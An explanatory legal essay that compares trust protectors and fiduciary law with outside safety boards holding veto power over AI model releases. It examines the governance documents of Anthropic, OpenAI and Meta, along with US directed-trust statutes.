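# Fiduciary duties for independent bodies holding veto power over AI developers

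## What a trust protector is and why the comparison fits an AI safety board

A safety board is an outside body, such as a trust, committee or panel, that can veto specified steps by an AI developer, such as releasing a new model, by withholding its consent. A few developers already answer to bodies of roughly this kind. Outside trustees elect directors at Anthropic, and a safety committee at OpenAI can hold back a release. New laws may create more of these bodies. The drafters of a board's charter have to settle what its members may consider, whose interests they serve, and what happens when they are wrong or compromised. Drafters have little AI-specific law to copy, but they can draw more on the law of trusts. For about forty years, wealthy families have given people called protectors a veto over the managers of their property, and judges have had to work out what protectors owe and to whom.

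### The people in a trust

In a trust, a person called the settlor transfers assets to a trustee. The trustee becomes their legal owner but must manage them for the beneficiaries the settlor chose, on terms the settlor set, usually in a trust deed. For example, a woman might transfer her shares in the family firm to a trust company to hold for her grandchildren. The trust company appears on the share register and votes the shares, but it may not spend the dividends on itself, and if it goes bankrupt its own creditors cannot take the shares. The international convention that Britain adopted in the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* defines a trust by these features: the assets form a separate fund, title is in the trustee's name, and the trustee is accountable for managing them.

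Many family trusts are discretionary, which means the trustee chooses which beneficiaries receive money, how much and when. A settlor with views on those choices can leave the trustee a letter of wishes. The trustee must consider the letter but need not follow it.

A protector is a person other than the trustee who holds powers over the trust. There is no standard list of these powers. *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026), a judgment of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, mentions vetoes over payments of capital to beneficiaries and over dealings in particular shares. It also mentions control over who the trustees are, who belongs to the class of beneficiaries, what information beneficiaries receive and which country's law governs the trust. A veto is usually a clause in the deed that forbids the trustees to do a certain thing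 without the protector's prior written consent. The trustees work out a proposal and bring it to the protector, who can agree or decline but cannot pay out the money in their place.

"Protector" is a convenient label, and the holder's duties depend on the trust deed and the governing law, whereas a trustee's duties come with the office. American lawyers also use the terms "trust adviser" and "trust director". In *Trust Protectors*, an overview for an American Bar Association magazine, Huber (2017) warns that neither "protector" nor "adviser" has a built-in definition.

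### Why settlors began to appoint protectors

Outsiders held powers over trustees before the term "protector" was used for them. An English court dealt with such an arrangement in a 1949 tax case, and American settlors had long used advisers for tasks such as directing a trust's investments. Protectors became common only from the mid to late 1980s, in offshore trusts, which are based in places such as Bermuda or Jersey where neither the settlor nor the beneficiaries usually live.

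Settlors of offshore trusts appointed protectors mainly because their trustees were distant and unfamiliar. A settlor who creates a trust at home can appoint a relative, a friend or the family solicitor as trustee, or can serve in person. An offshore trustee is normally a local trust company that knows very little about the family. The law firm Kennedys, in *An introduction to the use of protectors*, cites the suggestion that tax rules in countries such as the UK deterred settlors from acting as trustees of non-resident trusts themselves. American settlors who moved assets abroad to shield them also worried about relying on an unknown professional in an unfamiliar country, as Huber recounts, and commonly named a friend or lawyer as protector, with power to replace the trustee or move the trust elsewhere. In some countries, trusts themselves were unfamiliar. Guernsey Finance's *The development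 of the use and role of protectors* describes protectors as a way to placate cautious settlors who disliked giving a trustee unfettered control.

The family in the Bermuda case closely fits the pattern. In 1989 and 1990, Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of the family's trusts. The beneficiaries lived in England and barely knew the new trustees, and by early 1991 the family and its advisers were considering protectors.

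These accounts suggest two motives for appointing a protector. One is knowledge, since a family friend can tell that a large gift to a nineteen-year-old is a bad idea and a trust company in Hamilton perhaps cannot. The other is control. Kennedys lists the settlor's wish to keep some control among the usual reasons for the appointment, and notes that the first protector is often the settlor. *Regularizing the Trust Protector* (Miller 2018) similarly describes the office as extra security that trustees will carry out the settlor's intentions. The difference matters a good deal for an AI developer, because a founder can choose board members for their judgement about dangerous models or for their loyalty to the founder, and the charter may not show which.

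### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person, or for a purpose, and so may not put their own interests first. The standard example is a trustee. Many protectors are fiduciaries, but not all, and the legal outcome of any dispute about a veto depends mostly on whether the protector is one.

In *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025), a case about commissions that lenders paid to car dealers, the UK Supreme Court traced fiduciary duty to a person's undertaking. Courts judge objectively what role the person took on, even if that person never thought about legal duties. Influencing someone's decision is not enough to create the duty. Counsel for the lenders gave the example of a wine waiter who recommends a bottle as perfect with the food. The waiter plays a part in the diner's choice without promising to set the restaurant's interests aside.

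Once the duty exists, the no-conflict rule bars the fiduciary from any position in which personal interest might conflict with it. Nobody has to prove that the interest changed the decision. A protector whose own firm wants to buy the trust's shares should not approve the sale, even at a fair price, unless the beneficiaries know all the facts and agree.

Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must hand over any money made from the position unless the beneficiary gave informed agreement. Courts treat that money as the beneficiary's property from the moment it arrives. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), managers who had diverted a business opportunity from their companies asked the UK Supreme Court to consider whether they could have made the same profit without any breach. The court refused to change the law. Lord Briggs, with whom three of the other six judges agreed, reasoned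 that the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that it works because repayment is inevitable. A court can still grant the fiduciary an allowance for work and skill.

A third rule, the proper purpose rule, confines a power to the ends for which the settlor gave it. According to Briggs and Richards, a protector may not use the veto to cajole trustees into accepting the protector's views on matters that don't require the protector's consent. A safety board would misuse its veto in much the same way if it blocked a release until the company changed its pay policy.

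The duty of care is separate from the duty of loyalty. Paid professionals normally have to act with reasonable care and skill, including many who owe no one loyalty. A protector who skims a long proposal and signs it out of laziness has been careless but not disloyal. English judges therefore tend to reserve "fiduciary duty" for duties that only fiduciaries owe, and treat care as a professional duty. American usage is looser, and Huber, for example, treats duties of care as a consequence of fiduciary status. A charter that says only that members "owe fiduciary duties" could therefore mean different things in London and in Delaware, so it is safer to write out the standard of care.

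### Trusts and companies with a mission

Unlike the trusts described so far, a purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The convention in the 1987 Act also covers these trusts, and Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, has a statute for them.

A public benefit corporation is the nearest equivalent to a purpose trust among companies. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial returns, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its founding certificate. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain both forms from the drafter's side, having been outside counsel on an arrangement that combines them. In that arrangement, a purpose trust holds special shares in a public benefit corporation, and the trust's purpose mirrors the company's.

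With either form, a founder can write a mission into a legal document and give people a duty to pursue it. That duty is difficult to enforce because it is owed to a purpose, not to a person such as a grandchild, who could take a misbehaving trustee to court. Somebody else must therefore have the right to sue.

### A refused release, in trust terms

Suppose a developer's charter bars it from releasing a new model without the prior written consent of a five-member outside board. The managers finish a model and ask for consent, but the board refuses. The company replies that each week of delay costs it $100 million, or $1.3 billion over thirteen weeks. The consent clause has the same form as the one in a typical offshore trust deed, and the parties correspond to the parties to a trust.

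| Office in a trust | What the holder does | Counterpart at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | Creates the trust and sets its terms | The founder |
| Trustee | Owns and manages the property; proposes decisions | The management |
| Protector | Gives or withholds consent to specified decisions | The safety board |
| Beneficiary | Has the benefit of the trust and can enforce it | The public, or the company's stated mission |

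The clearest similarity between a trust protector and the safety board is that each can veto a few unusually important decisions while someone else does the managing. The board's five members cannot retrain the model or order the release of a different one. Both roles also exist to address a similar worry. A settlor who sends property offshore fears that strangers will handle it without understanding the family. A founder who takes on investors may fear that later managers, or the founder under enough commercial pressure, will stray from the mission.

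Studying trust protectors also has practical value because most offshore deeds specify which steps need the protector's consent but not how the protector should decide. If a drafter copies the usual clause into an AI charter, the charter will have the same gap, and board members will not know whether they may weigh the $100 million a week.

Fiduciary law also grew through comparisons of this kind. The UK Supreme Court recounted in *Hopcraft* that judges have often recognised fiduciary duties in commercial life by analogy with the trustee, and that company directors became fiduciaries of their companies in this way. A judge reviewing a safety board's refusal would probably reason similarly, but it is less certain which office they would compare the board to. The company director is an obvious alternative to the protector, particularly where the board sits inside the corporate structure.

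### Where the comparison strains

The second row of the table is the weakest, because a company's managers are not trustees of its models. A trustee holds property in a separate fund and, in the simplest case, has no stake in it. The developer owns its model and means to make money from it, and its directors owe their duties to the company. When a trustee and a fiduciary protector disagree about a payment, both are supposed to be serving the same beneficiaries, and Briggs and Richards hold that both have a duty to look for common ground. In the example, the managers who ask for consent and the board that refuses it may each be doing their job properly and still want different things. This gap is smaller, but remains, if the developer is a public benefit corporation, because its directors must weigh the public benefit against returns to stockholders.

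The roles in the table also overlap in practice. A founder often stays on as chief executive and so acts as both settlor and trustee. Trust law allows this, but a board that vetoes the founder's proposals is then checking the person who wrote the rules and perhaps picked its members.

Another problem is that the public is not a named class. The specimen deed in the Bermuda case, from 1951, covered six named beneficiaries and their spouses and descendants. People in such a class can complain to a court about a protector. Adults who know the facts can also agree to a conflict of interest or let a fiduciary keep a profit. Humanity as a whole can't do any of this, so if one of the five members owns shares in a rival developer, nobody can give the informed consent that would cure the problem. A charter therefore has to name someone who can approve exceptions, or else allow none. The public also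 wants incompatible things, because some people would gain from the new model next week and others would bear the risk.

Last, a family trust's errors mostly affect only the family. If a protector wrongly blocks a payment, a few relatives go without money for a time, and a court can often put that right with more money. Some trust disputes do affect outsiders. The trusts in the Bermuda case are worth billions of pounds and hold a large stake in a company, and the Privy Council heard the appeal in private partly because the litigation had market-sensitive consequences for that company. Still, an AI release can injure people with no connection to the developer, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, it cannot recall them. The usual remedies against a fiduciary, repaying profits and compensating proven losses, would come late and might reach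 few of those people. The harm from wrongly blocking a release is also easier to see than the harm from wrongly allowing one. The company in the example can put a price on the delay the day after the refusal, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the harm that the refusal may have prevented.

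## Finding out what an AI oversight body can actually block

A clause that bars a developer from releasing a model without an outside board's written consent leaves little doubt about who can stop the release. The best-known oversight bodies at AI developers have no clause quite so plain. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, OpenAI has a nonprofit parent with a safety committee, and Meta has an Oversight Board that rules on posts. The companies' announcements mostly explain the purpose of these bodies, which is a poor guide to what they can block. Anthropic (2026), for example, described its trust in July as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", which could mean a formal veto or just a regular discussion.

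To find out what an oversight body can block, a drafter has to read the certificates of incorporation, trust agreements, contracts and board resolutions that create it. The most important terms are which acts need the body's consent, what happens if it stays silent, what information it receives, and whether it can stop an act by refusing consent or has to work through directors.

### Reading the documents

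A consent power is usually a list of acts that the company may not do without the body's prior written approval. The power covers only the listed acts. If the list covers only the "release" of a model, the company can probably still run the model internally for months or give a copy to a business partner. Words such as "notify", "consult" and "advise" entitle the body to hear about a decision or comment on it, but the company may then go ahead without the body's consent.

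The effect of an oversight body's silence depends on how its veto clause is written. The usual protector clause requires prior written consent, so the company cannot proceed until the body gives it. Other clauses let the company announce a plan and proceed unless the body objects within a set time. The difference matters when members are ill, divided or waiting for data. If consent is required and each week of delay costs a developer $100 million, a body that needs thirty days to gather a quorum costs the company more than $400 million before it has decided anything. If the company can proceed unless the body objects, managers can get a plan through by sending the file too late for the body to review it before the deadline.

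A deadline that starts only when the file is complete reduces both problems. The California Attorney General (2025) obtained such a rule in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, and a notice that omits any required information does not count as filed. A charter could apply the same rule to requests to a safety board.

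Information rights need a separate check, because a body can't refuse a step it doesn't know about. Some bodies receive notice of a few listed events, and others are represented at board meetings. The check should cover whether the body gets information before the developer acts, who selects that information, and whether the body can demand more.

The last step is to find out whose refusal stops the act. A body has a direct veto if the company would break a binding rule by going ahead without the body's consent. It has an indirect veto if it can only choose, remove or persuade the people who make the decision. Trust deeds contain both kinds. One protector may be able to refuse a payment, while another can only replace the trustee who wants to make it, which may happen after the trustee has paid.

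### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the company said it was organised as a purpose trust under Delaware common law. The trust and the company share the purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly strikes the balance expected of a public benefit corporation.

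The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their successors and hold no equity in the company. Four were in office in October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when a trustee left to take a senior job at the company (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

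The trust elects directors through the only share of Class T stock, which carries no economic rights. Anthropic phased this power in as the company aged and raised money, and Morley and colleagues described the number of directors the trust elects as "gradually increasing". By October 2026 the trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post. The trust has used this power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic announced in April 2026.

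Anthropic had to describe these rights to investors before its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The covers of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describe the trust in the same way. The trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The trust's stock has no other vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

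Neither cover mentions a power to refuse consent to a model's release or any other business decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that Anthropic expressly denies in the S-1 that the trust or its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

On this evidence, the trust has no direct veto over deployment. But a prospectus cover is only a summary, and the word "generally" allows for narrower rights in the certificate of incorporation and the trust agreement, so anyone who wants to copy the arrangement should read both.

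Some press coverage credits the trust with more power than this. Four days before the first filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions. That is accurate if "block" includes electing directors who then vote no. As loops reads the certificate in force before the listing, the trust also had at least one direct veto, because nobody could convert the Class T stock into ordinary stock without its consent. That veto protected the trust's own position and had nothing to do with models.

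The trust's rights to information are similarly limited. Anthropic's announcement mentions "protective provisions" that entitle the trust to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The two examples loops gives from the later certificate are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The trust gets this notice in advance, presumably so that it can respond through its directors. But selling access to a model is different from transferring it, so an ordinary product launch may not trigger the notice. Kahn reports that the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. They may learn a good deal that way, though the company is free to ignore their advice.

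The trust's power depends on how its directors vote. Suppose management puts a release to a majority vote of all seven directors, and the trustees want to stop it. The trust's four directors can defeat the release if they all vote no. If one of them joins the other three in favour, it passes by four votes to three. The trustees can then remove that director and elect another, but this helps only if the new board votes again before the launch.

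The directors the trust selects may well disagree with the trustees in good faith, because directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh stockholders' returns. Anthropic describes the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership, and does not mention instructing them.

A vacancy weakens the trust further. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats it fills was empty, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders. According to loops, the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei could therefore have approved a release even if all three of the trust's directors had voted against it. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, so an indirect veto depends on its holders filling vacancies promptly.

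Management also has to bring the release to the board in the first place. In late October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan is a trust appointee, and loops infers that Liddell is too. But the committee belongs to the company, and any power it has to hold up a launch comes from the company's own rules.

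Until the listing, outsiders had to guess at much of this. On October 7, loops complained that the trust agreement was not public. A Voting Agreement was not public either. The trust was apparently a party to it, and it could have bound the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Complaints about the trust agreement are now out of date, because Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 on October 26, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

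The redactions Rijo describes are in the commercial agreements and cover things like chip prices and revenue targets, so the trust agreement may well be public in full. The Voting Agreement is more likely to be missing, since Rijo's list of exhibits includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a Voting Agreement. Companies often end such agreements when they go public, so this one may have lapsed.

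### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

At OpenAI, a nonprofit can appoint directors, and a committee of its board can directly stop releases. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is a Delaware corporation that controls the public benefit corporation running the business. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed it and obtained commitments in return for not objecting. California's terms are in its memorandum of October 27, and Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published a day later.

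The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Under the California memorandum it keeps this control for as long as it holds a special class of stock, Class N, and only the Foundation's own board can decide to give that stock up. While it holds the stock, the company also needs its prior written approval to:

- change the company's corporate governance guidelines;
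- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that can vote for directors, with some exceptions;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's rights as holder of the Class N stock.

Trust lawyers would recognise these as direct vetoes, and the company cannot act if the Foundation does not respond. None of them covers AI models, so with only these rights, the Foundation could refuse to let the company change its mission but would have to rely on its appointed directors to stop a launch.

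The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, has power over launches. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. Both attorneys general recorded that the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to halting the release of a model or AI system. It can do so even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release, so managers can't overturn a halt merely by showing that the model passed its tests.

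An outsider can be fairly confident that the committee can stop a launch it objects to, but it is less clear whether a launch needs the committee's approval in advance. Under a power to halt, a launch goes ahead unless the committee acts. But the California memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If that right covers every launch, none can go ahead until the committee approves it. The word "effective" is vague, as is the accompanying phrase "consistent with current practice", and the Delaware list does not mention an approval right. The contract should settle the question, but the memorandum only requires OpenAI to give it to California's attorney general, not to publish it.

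The attorneys general also secured a rule that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation and relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which allows a certificate to alter how a board normally runs a company. If the committee halted a launch at a cost of $100 million a week, the directors could not cite the lost revenue as a reason to resist.

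Whether the company's directors may consider money depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, welcomed the terms and pointed out that the attorneys general include all actions and decisions of the committee's members in the phrase. Once the committee has ordered a halt, the directors therefore can't treat it as a purely commercial dispute. But the memorandum doesn't define the phrase any further, so if the committee has not acted, the directors may have to judge for themselves whether a question is about safety.

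As chair, Kolter has better information rights than Anthropic's trustees appear to have. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information that directors regularly receive, plus anything else the company shares with its board on AI safety and security. These rights cover only what reaches the board. If managers don't report a troubling test result to the directors, the committee would have to find it through its separate authority to oversee and review the company's safety practices.

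The documents behind these powers also differ in strength. The rule that directors consider only the mission is in a certificate of incorporation, which is relatively hard to change. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the Foundation's board passed on September 15, 2024, and a board can normally revise its own resolutions. The memorandum makes a quiet revision harder by requiring the Foundation to notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. A drafter who wants a veto to survive even if the parent's board changes its mind should put it in the certificate.

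### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It has no role in releasing AI models, but it is a useful comparison because its trust agreement has been public for years and Meta accepts its rulings on individual posts as binding.

The legal structure consists of a trust, a limited liability company and the Board. In October 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, transferred money to a Delaware trust with a non-charitable purpose. Anthropic's trust is also a purpose trust, but Meta's lawyers relied on Delaware's purpose trust statute, while Anthropic's announcement refers to common law. The trustees of Meta's trust formed the company, which they fund and manage, and the company administers the Board. The trustees' job is to keep the Board running, and the Board's members decide the cases, so a list of the trustees doesn't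 show who makes the decisions.

The trust agreement, as amended by the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), tasks the Board with making independent decisions about important pieces of content and issuing advisory opinions on Meta's content policies. The agreement contains a commitment that Meta and its platforms "intend to follow" the individual decisions, but no matching commitment for the advisory opinions. A careful drafter would write "shall follow" instead, because a company that sincerely intended to comply in 2023 and later changed its mind could argue that it had kept its word under the current phrase.

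The Board also acts later than a protector does. Meta does not need its consent before taking a post down or leaving it up. People can ask the Board to review the decision afterwards, and if nobody asks, the decision stands. Review after the fact works tolerably well for posts, because a company can restore a deleted post or delete one it wrongly left up. It would work badly for a model whose weights the developer had already published. Even if customers could reach the model only through the developer's servers, a later reversal could not undo what they had already done with it.

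Meta funds the trust, which is irrevocable, so the company cannot reclaim what it has given. With limited exceptions, however, the agreement does not oblige Meta or anyone else to give more. Meta can also veto any amendment the trustees propose to the agreement. A body can therefore have binding authority over each case it hears and still depend on the company for its budget and the terms of its existence.

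An oversight body's legal form is a weak guide to its power. Anthropic and Meta both used Delaware purpose trusts. Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's board but has no apparent say over any single product. Meta's trust supports the Oversight Board, which can reverse the company's decision on a single post but has no part in choosing Meta's directors. OpenAI's committee has the strongest power over releases of the three, although it is formally only a subcommittee of a nonprofit's board.

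### A veto over deployment and a power to appoint

The two kinds of power are easiest to tell apart just before a launch. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, and its oversight body sees alarming test results on Wednesday. At OpenAI, the committee can order a halt, and the company would breach its commitments by going ahead. Anthropic's trustees can call the directors they elected. If those directors aren't persuaded, the trustees can start replacing them, but the new directors would then have to meet, understand the results, and outvote or dismiss the managers, a process that could take weeks.

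Appointing directors has some advantages over holding a veto. A veto holder can only block the acts on its list, while directors can fire the chief executive, order more safety research or delay a training run that no consent clause mentions. Anthropic's case for its design rests on this wider influence. It expected the board to keep making the important decisions, and expected directors who answer to the trust to have better incentives when making them. A trust that elects directors also doesn't need to evaluate each model itself, which is practical for five trustees who have other jobs.

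The trustees' views affect a particular release only if other people act on them, which is a weakness. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and adds that founders and employees together can overrule it. That may be too harsh, but a founder who wants outsiders to be able to stop a dangerous release should write a clause that names the release and requires their consent. The power to elect a majority of the board does not replace such a clause, although a charter can provide for both, as OpenAI's arrangements do.

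| Body | Legal form | Act it can block | Route | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Delaware purpose trust | Conversion of its own Class T stock, under the certificate before the listing; no apparent veto over releases | Direct for the stock; otherwise through the four directors it elects | Certificate of incorporation; trust agreement |
| OpenAI Foundation | Delaware nonprofit corporation | Six kinds of corporate act, including a change of mission or a sale of the company | Direct, by withholding written approval; otherwise through the directors it appoints | Company's certificate of incorporation; California memorandum |
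| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the Foundation's board | Release of a model or AI system | Direct, by ordering a halt and perhaps by withholding approval | Foundation board's resolution of September 2024; contract with the company; California memorandum |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Panel run by a limited liability company under a Delaware purpose trust | Meta's decision on an individual post | Direct, but only on review after the decision | Trust agreement, as amended in 2023 |

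## Deciding whether the veto holder owes fiduciary duties

Suppose a developer cannot release a model without its safety board's consent, and one board member refuses because the delay will help a rival company in which she owns shares. If her veto is a fiduciary power, she has broken her duty and a court can set the refusal aside. If it is a personal power, she may have done nothing wrong. The consent clause could be worded the same way in both cases, so a charter should state which kind of power it creates.

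### Personal and fiduciary powers

The holder of a personal power may use it for selfish reasons, or never consider using it. One example is a landlord's right to refuse a tenant's request to sublet or keep a pet. Briggs and Richards used leases to explain that a bare right of veto puts its holder under no constraint, "save perhaps an obligation of good faith". Any requirement that the landlord have a reasonable ground for refusing comes from the lease or a statute, not from the veto.

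Family trusts contain personal powers too. A man might leave property in trust and let his widow decide which of their children will receive it when she dies. American lawyers call this a power of appointment. The widow can choose her favourite child, provided the deed allows that choice. According to *Making Directed Trusts Work* (Morley and Sitkoff, 2018), countless estate plans depend on the rule that she owes no fiduciary duty.

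A fiduciary power comes with an office. Its holder must consider whether to use it and must decide for the benefit of the people or purpose the office serves. The holder cannot sell the decision, and the rules against profits, conflicts and improper purposes apply.

Courts tell the two apart by reading the whole document and working out what the settlor intended. An express statement helps, but many deeds lack one. *Piedmont*, a Jersey case that Briggs and Richards discuss, concerned two family trusts. Only one of the deeds stated that the protector acted as a fiduciary, but the court found that the protector was a fiduciary under the other deed too.

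When the deed doesn't state whether the holder owes fiduciary duties, the holder's own stake is an important clue. A power that affects nobody but its holder is normally personal. In the Pugachev litigation, an English judge held in 2017 that a protector who was also a beneficiary could use his powers selfishly. Judges also ask whether the trust can work without the holder. If it can't, the settlor probably did not mean the post as a private privilege. In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, an Isle of Man case from the 1990s, the trustee needed a protector's consent for several crucial steps, but there was no protector. The court held that it could appoint one, just as it could appoint a trustee. One of the judges added that a protector must consider his powers in good faith from the beneficiaries' point of view.

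A clause denying fiduciary duty does not always free the veto holder from every duty. In a 2013 Bermuda case, the protector of a trust was also its principal beneficiary, and the deed provided that he owed no fiduciary duty and was liable only for fraud or dishonesty. When another beneficiary asked for the trust's accounts, the protector refused his consent. The Bermuda Court of Appeal held that he still had to decide in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. A founder who describes a safety board as "non-fiduciary" might therefore get a board whose members rarely pay damages but still can't refuse consent for any reason they like.

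Most of these clues suggest that a typical safety board is a fiduciary. Its members are outsiders with no stake in the product, they serve a stated mission, and other people replace them when they leave. But if a cloud computing supplier invests in a developer and negotiates a right to approve major releases, a court would probably let the supplier use that right to protect its investment.

### What US statutes presume

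Many US states have a statute that determines whether a protector is a fiduciary if the trust deed does not. The older model is section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code, a draft law that many states have copied with changes. Under the version in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, anyone other than a beneficiary who holds a "power to direct" is presumptively a fiduciary. That person must act in good faith with regard to the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' interests, and is liable for any loss from a breach. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Powers to direct* has nearly the same rule but also applies it to beneficiaries who hold such a power.

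A protector with only a veto could argue that section 808 does not apply, because the protector can stop the trustee but cannot direct the trustee to do anything. Maryland's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, closes this gap by covering powers to "direct, consent to, or disapprove" a trustee's decisions. It also requires the holder to act reasonably under the circumstances.

A newer model, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017), calls the holder of such a power a trust director. Section 8 gives the director the same duties and liabilities as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances". Morley, the drafting committee's reporter, and Sitkoff, its chair, argue that whoever has a power over a trust is best placed to bear responsibility for that power. They also criticise older statutes for calling a director a "fiduciary" without specifying which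 kind, since trustees, agents and company directors owe different duties. Maine has repealed its section 808, and California adopted the newer Act in 2023.

Three details of the Act would suit a safety board. Its duty covers the "exercise or nonexercise" of a power, so it applies whether the board refuses, approves or fails to answer. A director has no general duty to monitor the trustee, and Morley and Sitkoff explain that a settlor can delay the director's duty until someone asks for a decision. A director who relies on information from the trustee is also not liable for a resulting breach unless the director commits wilful misconduct. On an AI board, this rule would protect members whom the developer misled with false test results.

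Section 5 leaves out the power to appoint or remove a trustee or trust director. Morley and Sitkoff explain that such powers were already common before directed trusts and that the drafters did not want to disrupt them. The holder must follow any conditions in the deed, but if there are none, can dismiss a trustee without showing cause. This is a serious gap for an AI developer, because a founder could accept a board with full fiduciary duties, keep a personal power to replace its members, and dismiss anyone who vetoes a release. If anyone outside the board can appoint or remove its members, the charter should make that power fiduciary too.

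Section 3313(a) of the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* covers protectors with a veto. Under it, people with authority to direct, consent to or disapprove a fiduciary's decisions are fiduciaries themselves when they use that authority, unless the deed provides that they act in a nonfiduciary capacity. Morley and Sitkoff cite a 2017 case about a trust created by Ronald Mount, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a complaint against a trust director because the trust's terms contained such a provision.

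Other states have made some duties compulsory. According to Morley and Sitkoff's 2018 survey of the statutes, an Illinois deed could not excuse a director from the duty to act in the good faith, reasonable belief that the decision was in the trust's best interests. In New Hampshire, a protector had to act in good faith even if the deed granted "absolute" or "uncontrolled" discretion.

Arizona and Alaska start from the opposite presumption. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Trust protector*, a protector is neither a trustee nor a fiduciary unless the trust deed provides otherwise. But the Arizona Revised Statutes (2010) also contained a version of section 808, under which the holder of a "power to direct" was presumed to be a fiduciary. Two Arizona advisers with the same veto might therefore have different duties because one deed used the word "protector". Under the slightly different rule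 in Alaska Statutes' *Trust Protector*, a protector is not "liable or accountable as a trustee or fiduciary" for acts in the role, subject to the deed's terms.

| Law | Does it clearly cover a veto? | Position if the deed is silent | Can the deed change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 808 (Hawaii, Massachusetts) | No; it covers a "power to direct" | Presumptively a fiduciary | Yes, because the status is only a presumption |
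| Uniform Directed Trust Act, section 8 | Yes, through a broad definition of powers over a trust | Same duties as a trustee | Only as far as a deed could change a trustee's duties |
| Delaware, section 3313 | Yes, by name | Fiduciary | Yes, it can make the holder a nonfiduciary |
| Arizona, section 14-10818 | Yes, if the holder is a "protector" | Not a fiduciary | Yes, it can impose the duties |
| Alaska, section 13.36.370 | Yes, if the holder is a "protector" | Not liable as a fiduciary | Yes, it can impose liability |

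Under section 3313, a Delaware trustee who obeys an adviser's direction is liable only for wilful misconduct. If the trust deed has also made the adviser a nonfiduciary, the beneficiaries may have no one to sue over a bad decision. The ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts* raises this problem about every state that allows nonfiduciary directors. In Delaware the gap is slightly smaller for vetoes, because the trustee is still liable for gross negligence as well as wilful misconduct when the adviser refuses or fails to give consent.

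These statutes were written for people who hold powers over trusts, and few AI safety boards hold such powers. Anthropic's trustees owe duties because they are trustees, regardless of section 3313. A committee with a contractual veto over a company's releases is not advising a trustee. A court would probably hesitate to treat the company's directors as fiduciaries and its certificate of incorporation as a "governing instrument" under section 3313. Delaware defines both terms loosely enough to make the argument possible, but the definitions sit in a part of the code about estates and trusts. A drafter who wants trustee-like duties should copy the language of the 2017 Act into the charter rather than assume that the law will impose them.

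### A veto alone is usually not control

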